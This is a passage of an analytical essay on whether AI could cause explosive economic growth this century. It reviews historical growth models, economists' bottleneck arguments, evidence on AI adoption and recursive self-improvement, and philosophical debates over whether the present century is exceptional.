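The date for industry is so late because the fit makes the change from farming very gradual. Hanson suggests that an economy may have to reach a certain size before a faster mode becomes possible. The new mode would begin as a small part of the old economy and grow at its own pace until it took over. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double.

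The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Before humans, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, and Hanson compares hunting with that growth to get a third ratio of about 150. If the next mode of growth outpaces industry by one of these ratios, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he describes the change more loosely, as a shift within a century or so to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

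The timing is much less certain. Hanson assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry has already raised output more than hunting or farming did, so by one calculation the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other calculations give dates between 2067 and 2120. If modes lasted for a similar number of years rather than doublings, there would be no reason to expect a new one soon, because farming dominated for over 6,000 years.

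Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted in 1900. World product grew 37-fold over the twentieth century. His preferred three-mode model predicted only a 22-fold rise, while an alternative with four modes predicted 35-fold. Recent growth also fits the three-mode model poorly. The model implies that the doubling time should be falling towards 6.3 years, but the world economy was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. He is extrapolating from two economic transitions and a comparison with animal brains, which is very little evidence for such a precise forecast.

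### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts that the record shows smooth acceleration. He argues that the early data are too poor to show it, and that a few separate revolutions fit the evidence about as well. He also objects that Kremer's main result shows little more than that population growth is faster now than it used to be.

Kremer's own tables include estimates of the world's population around the year 1 ranging from 133 million to 300 million. An error of that size can change the estimated growth rate over the next thousand years from fast to slow by pre-industrial standards.

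The period between the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution is the most useful for deciding between the two views. If growth depended smoothly on population, it should have sped up during those millennia. Kremer calculates that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.073% from then until 1600. But the first average includes several thousand years in which most people were still foragers. From 4000 BC to the year 1, the same data give 0.080% a year, slightly faster than in the later period, when there were many times more people to have ideas. These figures don't show an upward trend, though plagues and wars may have hidden one.

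Garfinkel also collected radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate spurts of growth in different parts of the world. If so, world totals could show a single gradual acceleration that no region experienced.

Roodman's main reply is that much of Garfinkel's critique tests the wrong claim, namely that the economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which means a *B* of exactly 1. An explosion only requires *B* to be above zero, and Roodman's own estimate is about half of Kremer's. He also points out that critics seldom say exactly how to test their alternatives, and that nobody has a simple equation that produces separate revolutions.

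He is right about *B*, but a lower value doesn't make the data better. If growth didn't speed up between 4000 BC and 1600, the evidence for a *B* above zero comes mostly from the arrival of farming and of industry, as we would expect under Garfinkel's alternative. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. But he doesn't think separate episodes make an explosion implausible, since a series of ever faster modes like Hanson's would also head towards infinity.

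In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky writes that he would look to replace Roodman's projection if Garfinkel is right. His best guess is that the replacement would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. He cites Hanson's forecast but concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

Karnofsky uses the historical record for two purposes, and Garfinkel's critique weakens only the first. The first is to support the theory that technology could set off a feedback loop like the one in Kremer's model. Without a past example of smooth acceleration, that theory loses some of its support. The second is to answer people who say that transformative AI would break a long pattern of constant growth and therefore needs extraordinary evidence. Separate revolutions are enough for this, because they show that growth rates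 have changed enormously before. But past revolutions don't show that another has a good chance of happening this century, so Karnofsky's best guess seems too confident to rest on the historical record alone.

### Why the feedback weakened

All the models of acceleration need extra output to produce extra inventors. For most of history it did, because better technology meant more people. The equation for ideas in the previous section, in which productivity grows at the rate cL<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>, shows how much this mattered. While population followed technology, a 1% improvement in *A* raised *L* by 1/α percent. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of population proportional to L<sup>λ − αβ</sup>, so the *B* for population is

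B = λ − αβ

Kremer's figures for the modern and pre-industrial periods together imply a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. With α at a third, *B* is 1. Even if λ is only 1 and β is 2.5, the median estimate from Bloom and colleagues, *B* is about 0.17 and growth still accelerates. Ideas became harder to find, but each improvement supported enough extra people to make up for it. (The result is sensitive to α. With the 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England before 1760, a β of 2.5 would make *B* negative.)

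Kremer's fuller model explains how the acceleration in growth ended. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises, and eventually births fall. More output then no longer leads to more people, so nothing makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. In Jones's model too, births rise with wages at first and then fall, and long-run growth in income per person is proportional to population growth.

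Population growth no longer follows Kremer's rule. For today's 8 billion people, the rule would give growth of over 4% a year, but the actual rate is about 1% or less.

Probably the strongest reason to doubt Roodman's dates is that higher output per person no longer makes population grow faster in rich countries. He estimated *B* mostly from millennia in which extra output fed extra people, and his equation has no separate population variable to reflect this change. Even his model with several inputs assumes that higher output per person speeds up population growth, with only a small adjustment for technology's effect on births. His calculation that ideas becoming harder to find can't stop the acceleration depends on that assumption.

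For growth to keep accelerating, something else would have to turn output into new ideas. Countries can put a larger share of their people into research, and Jones's result suggests that better rewards for inventors did much to raise that share in the past. But if one person in a hundred now does research, the share can double fewer than seven times before everyone is a researcher. The feedback could continue for longer only if people could buy more research effort without raising more children, for example with machines that do researchers' work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively, because people can then invest extra output in machines that produce still more.

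## Artificial intelligence as the expected cause of the next transformation

People who expect another transformation this century think artificial intelligence could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas, which broke when richer families began to have fewer children. A country could then spend its extra output on machines that do research instead of waiting for new researchers to grow up.

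In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson asked whether the restored loop could cause "explosive growth", which he defined as growth in world product of more than 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years. He judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was highly plausible as population growth slows.

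### When the loop would speed up growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, state the condition for acceleration in a simple model. Suppose machines can do every job. Output *Y* then depends only on technology *A* and the stock of machines *K*, which includes the AI systems that do people's work:

Y = AK<sup>κ</sup>

If κ is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Research raises *A* in the way described earlier, where λ measures the effect of extra research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if

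λ/β + κ > 1

For example, suppose the economy doubles both its machines and its research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/β from the work of Bloom and colleagues on the American economy, so twice the research eventually multiplies technology by 2<sup>0.32</sup>, or 1.25. If κ is 1, the extra machines also double output, making it 2.5 times as large in total. That is more than enough for another doubling of machines and research, so each round of growth is bigger than the last. Today people do most of the work, and κ is only about a third. The same doubling then raises output by about 57%, which is too little for another doubling.

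The condition holds for any κ above 0.68, so moderately diminishing returns would not prevent acceleration. A much bigger assumption is that machines can do every job. Trammell and Korinek review models of different kinds of automation and find that machines able to produce everything, including more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed this up but might not cause such growth by itself.

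Erdil and Besiroglu also consider growth without new ideas. They estimate that an AI system as productive as an average American worker might cost about $15,000 in computing, based on chip prices at the time and a guess that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then add such workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year.

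But the $15,000 covers only the computer. A machine that fits pipes or bathes patients needs a body with hands, which costs extra. The estimate also assumes that software can be as efficient as the human brain, and nobody knows when, or whether, that will be true.

### Weak links

Suppose a job takes ten hours and a machine can do nine hours of the work instantly. The job still takes an hour, so the worker can finish at most ten times as many jobs, however good the machine becomes. Many economists think the same limit applies to the whole economy. If 90% of the work becomes instantaneous and 10% keeps its old speed, the economy as a whole goes only ten times faster.

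As machines make some things cheap, the work they cannot do takes up a growing share of spending and holds back the rest of the economy. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this effect into a model of AI in 2017. In the model, growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, though it can explode if they take over all of production and all of research.

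Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines did a share *s* of the economy's work in unlimited amounts. Output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

where σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. At 1 or above, no task is essential. The lower σ is, the more the scarcest tasks limit everything else.

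| Share of the economy that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

*Output as a multiple of its earlier level, calculated from Jones and Tonetti's formula*

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Unlimited software would then add about 1% to output. If machines did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of labour and a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19%.

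This calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged and ignores what the displaced workers do next. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% instead. The true figure would depend on how many displaced workers could make such a move, for example from accounting to electrical work. The table also shows that the gain depends heavily on σ when machines do most of the work. With 90% of work automated, the gain is less than threefold at a σ of 0.3 and a thousandfold at 0.75.

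Even a tenfold rise in output would be an enormous change. World income per person has risen about thirteenfold since 1800. A tenfold rise in output would mean growth of 4.7% a year if it took 50 years, or 12% a year if it took 20. So even if weak links prevent infinite output, a transformation this century remains possible. How quickly machines could take over the first 90% of the work matters more than whether output has a limit.

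### How fast the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti simulate this with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas allow more automation. They calibrate it to American data since 1950. To estimate which tasks machines took over in each period, they use ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the distant future, in which machines eventually do all tasks, nearly all, or 97% of them. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so we could not learn which assumption is right from growth over the next few decades.

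If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, economic growth would approach 10% a year by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. However, this projection starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

The history of computers supports the slower version. The economist Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), repeats Charles Jones's estimate that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person still kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

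This is a good explanation of why computers did not speed up growth, but it is weaker evidence about AI. People who expect explosive growth predict machines that can also choose the matrix. If they are right, the last fifty years are a poor guide to future growth, just as earlier booms were a poor guide once coal had replaced firewood.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) argues that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough. In its model, advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation where machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, where its equations give infinite growth, within six years.

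The huge gap between this result and Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation comes from different assumptions about both bottlenecks and the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) also predicts much earlier automation than Jones does, and therefore growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Historical data can help estimate the strength of weak links, but they can't show when machines will be able to do jobs no machine has done before.

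### How quickly businesses use AI

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth. He reasoned that AI would profitably take over a little under 5% of tasks within ten years and save about 15% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 1% over the decade, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of these inputs and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year.

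Acemoglu's method is sensible for forecasting the next few years, but it counts only savings on existing work and leaves out faster research, the part of the process that could make growth accelerate. His estimate and Davidson's are therefore mostly about different effects, and a small effect by 2034 would not rule out a large one by 2070.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. The last stage is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for instance, took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have effects on the scale of electricity or the Industrial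 Revolution, but over many decades.

The evidence from businesses so far fits this view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. The recent improvement in American productivity growth is also well within the range of the past century.

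These measures probably miss some benefits. Cunningham and colleagues also cite experiments that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and the total value greatly exceeded AI companies' revenue. Still, better measurement would not bring the present numbers close to explosive growth.

AI companies are an exception to slow adoption because they can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures research output, since AI can write long programs that achieve little. But an acceleration could begin inside these companies long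 before most businesses have reorganised.

### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is now improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI would improve at an increasing rate even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This is a stricter test than whether AI helps with AI research, which it clearly does.

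Their condition multiplies three quantities:

1. *How much AI algorithms improve with extra research effort.* Better algorithms need less computing to train a model of the same ability. One estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The number of researchers and the supply of chips have also grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this quantity at 1.
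2. *How much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable.* They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one. Nobody has a good estimate of this quantity.
3. *How much capability increases as algorithms improve.* The index rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.

The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1. This requires the second quantity to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must increase effective research by at least 15%.

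To estimate roughly how much each point adds to productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that it makes them about four times as productive. If that is right, each point adds about 9%, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is roughly 4. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit. The researchers conclude that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, though the effect of each point seems to be growing.

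The conclusion is less secure than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. Another estimate in the paper has algorithms improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. With no other change, that would make the first quantity about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the paper's rough figure of 9%. But companies have recently put far more computing into automated research, so research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same authors for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

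Tests of what AI can do in research give mixed results. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, beat human researchers on some optimisation problems even when the humans had 40 hours, but AI models did badly on complex debugging. METR also tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, people had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and the AI models made only small further contributions. The test was hard because the models started from that human work, when the easiest gains were probably gone, but researchers at AI companies also have to improve on work that others have already optimised.

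### What could limit automated research

Even if AI can do more of the research, a shortage of some other input might hold back progress. AI researchers need chips to run both the experiments and the AI systems that propose them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on computing and training data among the main reasons progress might slow. Cunningham and colleagues add that recent algorithms may work best on very large models. If so, better algorithms would eventually stop helping a company that could not get more computing power.

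Research doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of AI self-improvement, in which better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips. But some research has to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the last, so ten times as many researchers would not finish it ten times sooner.

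Having more researchers is also different from having better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the simple model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Like population growth in Kremer's model, an increase in the amount of work adds minds that can't necessarily solve harder problems.

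This seems a serious objection to forecasts based only on the number of automated researchers. It does not rule out acceleration, because AI models have been gaining new abilities as well as becoming cheaper to run.

An acceleration in AI research could also have little effect on the rest of the economy. AI can practise software and mathematics easily because a computer can check the answer at once. It might improve rapidly at such work, and so at making its own algorithms more efficient, but much more slowly at running a school or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to bring breakthroughs in fields like mathematics and computational chemistry, but slow progress elsewhere.

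The economy could still feed back into AI, because AI companies can spend their revenue, which has grown around threefold a year, on chips and data. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that these wider loops could transform society without superhuman AI, although they might take five to 20 years rather than a few months. Public opposition could slow them further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data centre projects that developers cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

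### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Forecasts of AI capability are easy to confuse with forecasts of economic growth, partly because early writers combined them. Ajeya Cotra, whose work Karnofsky relied on for his 2021 probabilities, defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20 to 30% a year. Her forecast therefore depended on economics as well as technology.

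More recent forecasts usually describe what AI systems can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one in May 2026. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. METR published a smaller survey in August 2025 on whether AI progress would speed up.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
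|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI by 2036 | over 10% |
| | by 2060 | about 50% |
| | by 2100 | about two in three |
| Clark, 2026 | An AI system that could build its own successor without help, by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Economists, Forecasting Research Institute | "Moderate" AI progress by 2030 | 47% |
| | "Rapid" AI progress by 2030 | 14% |
| Experts, METR survey | Growth in effective computing triples by 2029 | 20% |
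| Superforecasters, METR survey | The same | 8% |

In the moderate scenario, AI runs partly independent laboratories and completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a company as well as a very capable chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting competitions. "Effective computing" combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms.

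The probabilities in the table are for different events, so they can't be averaged into a single date for transformative AI. Clark's forecast, for instance, would come true if AI could build a successor, even if that successor had no effect on most jobs. Clark knows more than most people about what AI companies are doing, but his company benefits financially when people believe AI will soon be very powerful.

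AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The forecast for when machines could fully take over every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together. They must partly reflect how the questions made researchers think about the problem, which makes them less precise than they appear.

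Parts of the moderate scenario arrived before 2030. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat people on some optimisation problems with a 40-hour limit, which is about five working days. Those problems are much narrower than most coding, and the scenario also requires robots that can do basic housework, so the economists' forecasts have not yet failed.

### Forecasts of economic growth

Forecasts of growth vary much more than forecasts of capability. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts Acemoglu's figure of 0.1 percentage points a year with a suggestion from Epoch AI that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain preconditions are met. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced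 AI arrives.

The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper on the survey, reports a median forecast for American growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. If AI progress were rapid, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year. The economists' 80% ranges for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

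Davidson had found similar caution in an earlier survey of growth experts, all of whom were at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year up to 2100. He pointed out that nobody had told those experts about the long acceleration of world economic output or asked them about advanced AI. This can't explain the newer result, because the economists had a detailed description of machines that could do almost any job.

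Over 20 years, growth of 3.5% a year doubles the economy, while growth of 30% multiplies it by 190. Since the economists were answering a question about very capable machines, their disagreement with Erdil and Besiroglu is mainly about economics rather than technology. The economists say firms will take time to adopt AI, power stations and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and political conflict will hold back growth. Some also argue that no developed economy has sustained growth of 10% a year or more.

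The lack of precedent is the weakest of these reasons, because no economy had sustained modern growth before the nineteenth century either. The delays are a strong reason to doubt explosive growth by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect growth of 3.5% in 2050, because firms would by then have had twenty years to build power stations and reorganise, with machines doing much of the work.

Some economists expected rapid AI progress to lower measured growth because many people might stop working. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast was that 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. But if machines could do the jobs people left, output would fall much less than it does when people stop working today. A forecast of modest growth in that scenario therefore depends on there being a lot of essential work that machines still can't do, or that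 people won't let them do.

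## Whether living in an exceptional century is improbable

Many people find it absurd to forecast that the world will be transformed by 2100, even before they have looked at any economics or technology. Humans have lived through about 2,000 centuries, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours were the decisive one.

### One lifetime in 300,000 years

The essayist Freddie deBoer turned this reaction into a rule in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024). He named it after the Copernican principle in cosmology, which holds that people on Earth do not observe the universe from a privileged place. He assumes that our species is about 250,000 years old and will last another 50,000, then asks how likely a 100-year life is to overlap with the most important period in that span. He says such a life covers 0.33% of the span, but the correct figure is 0.033%, or one part in 3,000, so his error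 understates his case by a factor of ten.

DeBoer concludes that we should be extremely sceptical of anyone who thinks we live at a particularly important moment. He accepts that some people must live at such moments, but he would want extraordinary evidence that we do, partly because everyone tends to overrate their own time.

The arithmetic works only if the important event was equally likely to fall in any century. A reader of deBoer's essay compared relying on the arithmetic to judging a flight's safety by the usual rate of one crash in ten million departures when a wing has just come off, which makes the usual rate useless for that flight.

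The analogy with cosmology is also weak. On the largest scales, every region of the universe looks much like every other, so astronomers can judge whether a star is typical by averaging over a large enough volume. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that nobody can do the same for time, because the universe evolves. Galaxies are still forming stars, for example, but they will eventually stop. If the future is endless, the average rate of star formation over all time is zero, and today's rate is not typical.

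The same criticism applies to a well-known argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who in 1993 proposed predicting how long things will last from their present age. If you come across something at a random moment of its existence, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of that existence. Its future will then be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,000 and 8 million more years. The argument assumes that the present is a random moment in our history, which nobody can check.

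Ćirković and Balbi do not conclude that the present is special, and they allow comparisons within a period where the relevant quantity stays fairly uniform. Human history before 1800 might qualify, but the last two centuries are too different from it to be a random sample of the same thing.

### Years, people and growth

In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that the odds depend on the kind of event. Large asteroids strike at random times, so deBoer's method works for them. The number of great playwrights in a period depends on how many people live in it rather than how long it lasts, and about 7% of everyone ever born is alive now. For inventions, Alexander thinks the best measure is economic and technical progress, much of which is recent.

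To test deBoer's rule, Alexander asks when in its 300,000 years humanity came closest to destroying itself. He picks 1983, when deBoer was already alive and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Alexander chose the example himself, but nuclear war was impossible before the 1940s, so its risk isn't spread evenly over the years.

Alexander estimates that world product rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's life. He measures growth on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling counts equally, and concludes that about 20% of all growth happened in deBoer's lifetime. He makes a similar estimate for productivity, reading a graph by eye, and gets 15%. He takes 15% as the chance that the most exciting advance so far happened in that lifetime.

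The 20% seems to be about twice too high. The share is

ln(120/40) / ln(120 trillion / starting output)

and the top of the fraction is 1.1. Suppose four million people had $500 each in 10,000 BC. The starting output is then $2 billion, the economy has grown 60,000-fold since, and the bottom of the fraction is 11. That gives 10%. To get 20%, the world economy would have to start at about $490 billion, roughly twice its size in the year 1 even on the highest population estimates. Alexander's figure therefore fits a record that begins in the Middle Ages or later and leaves out the rise of farming. A longer record lowers the share further. Hanson's growth modes begin two million years ago, and on his figures it is about 6%.

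But even 6% is about 180 times deBoer's corrected figure, so Alexander's main objection survives the correction.

### From a share of past growth to a forecast

Alexander then estimates the chance of a "singularity", which he defines, following Hanson, as an economic change as large as the arrival of farming or industry. Two such changes have happened, so he doubles 15% to get about a 30% chance of another in our lifetimes.

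This step is a mistake as it stands. The 15% is a share of past growth, so doubling it gives the number of past revolutions we would expect to fall within deBoer's lifetime if we didn't know their dates. But we know that both began long before he was born.

Two revolutions occurred while the natural logarithm of world product rose by 11, or one for each rise of 5.5. If that rate holds and the economy grows by 2% a year from 2026 to 2100, the logarithm will rise by another 1.5, and the expected number of revolutions is 0.27. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e<sup>−0.27</sup>, or about 23%.

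| World growth per year until 2100 | Record from 10,000 BC | Record from 2 million BC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 4% |
| 1% | 13% | 8% |
| 2% | 23% | 15% |
| 3% | 33% | 22% |

*Illustrative chance of another revolution by 2100, if revolutions are spread evenly over logarithmic growth*

The longer record is probably fairer, because a count that starts just as farming appears will exaggerate how often revolutions happen. So Alexander's 30% is somewhat high but not absurd.

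These figures are very uncertain, though, because they are based on only two events. The true rate could easily be an eighth of the estimate or more than three times as high. Using growth as the measure is also a problem, because most of the growth since 1800 resulted from the Industrial Revolution, so the method treats the effects of one revolution as opportunities for the next. That is reasonable if larger economies are more likely to produce radically new technology, as Kremer and Hanson suppose, but critics such as Garfinkel doubt that the historical record shows this.

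### Earlier generations with equal cause

DeBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answered that by Alexander's reasoning, someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think they lived in extraordinary times. They did, and they would have been right. DeBoer thinks that daily life changed enormously between about 1870 and 1970. He writes that in the 1910s most Americans had no indoor plumbing or electricity, and about 15% of babies died in their first year. By 1960, infant mortality had fallen to 2.6%, and nearly every home had plumbing and electricity. Someone applying his principle in 1910 would not have expected any of these changes.

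His reply is stronger against the claim that the present is the most important time of all. Even if several generations in a row live through extraordinary change, they can't all live through the most extraordinary change, and Alexander's calculation gives no reason to think that ours does.

DeBoer also points to the slowdown in growth since about 1970. Between 1960 and 2010, American infant mortality fell from 2.6% to 0.6%, and men's life expectancy rose from just over 65 to about 76, but homes already had plumbing, refrigerators and telephones in 1960. The slowdown is a better reason for doubt than the length of human history, because it is evidence about the present. But it also fits poorly with his principle, because it implies that there was an exceptional century before growth slowed.

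Kling reports in *AI and the Economy* that in 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander that the economy would stay basically normal through February 2029. The LessWrong user zeshen quotes some of the terms, including that American unemployment must be no higher than 18% and GDP no more than 35% above its February 2026 level. GDP could grow by 10% a year within that limit. If deBoer wins, forecasts of a very early explosion will look bad, but forecasts for 2060 or 2100 will hardly be affected.

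### MacAskill on the most influential time

The philosopher William MacAskill argues more carefully against the idea that we live at what Derek Parfit called the hinge of history. He first made the argument in a blog post, MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and then in a book chapter. He asks whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a return of 5% a year, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so today's opportunities have to be unusually good to justify spending it now.

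MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, therefore defines a time as influential if people can expect to do a lot of good by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time. His main argument is about the prior, the probability we should start from before looking at specific evidence:

1. Knowing nothing else, you should think of yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever live. If there are *n* people in total, your chance of being among the *m* most influential is *m*/*n*.
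2. If civilisation spreads to the stars, *n* could be a trillion trillion. Even if it is only a hundred trillion, your chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a hundred million.
3. To raise that to 10%, you would need evidence about ten million times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A good randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about 3.

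He also finds the claim "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally improbable, but if someone deals the pack in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, if you conclude that you are among the most influential people ever, you should suspect your reasoning. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was the "one moment in 10,000 ages". (Li Si had a point, since the conquest began two thousand years of imperial rule.)

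A second argument, which does not depend on the prior, is that people can do more good with the same resources as they learn more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing of most long-term risks. People today know more, and their descendants will probably know more still. This is a good reason to expect future people to be more influential, unless some event soon makes the future much harder to change.

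### Ord's reply and the choice of prior

Another philosopher, Toby Ord, objected in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that MacAskill should not treat every century alike. If humanity dies out, or one group permanently imposes its values on the world, no later century can be decisive, so early centuries are more likely to be decisive than late ones.

Ord starts from Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has not happened in *n* periods, and its chance in each period is unknown but constant, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the outset. The chance that it happens in the next period is

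1/(n + 2)

For 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, the probability is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers a version of the calculation that gives more weight to very high and very low chances, which halves the result. He then measures history in lives rather than years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he treats the next century as a twentieth of history so far. This raises the probability to 5%, or 2.5% in the version he prefers. MacAskill's blog post started from a probability of 1 in 100,000.

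MacAskill replied that Ord's method can't be right for a superlative like "most influential". Suppose you know that exactly three people will ever live. By Laplace's rule, the chances that the first, second or third is the most influential are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential. He also objected that the result depends heavily on whether you start counting from, say, the origin of mammals or the first computers.

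Ord accepted that he would not use the rule for a superlative among a known number of people. He wanted to use it for events like extinction. If such an event happened, it would be unsurprising for the century in which it occurred to be the most influential. MacAskill noted that he and Ord were assigning probabilities to different claims.

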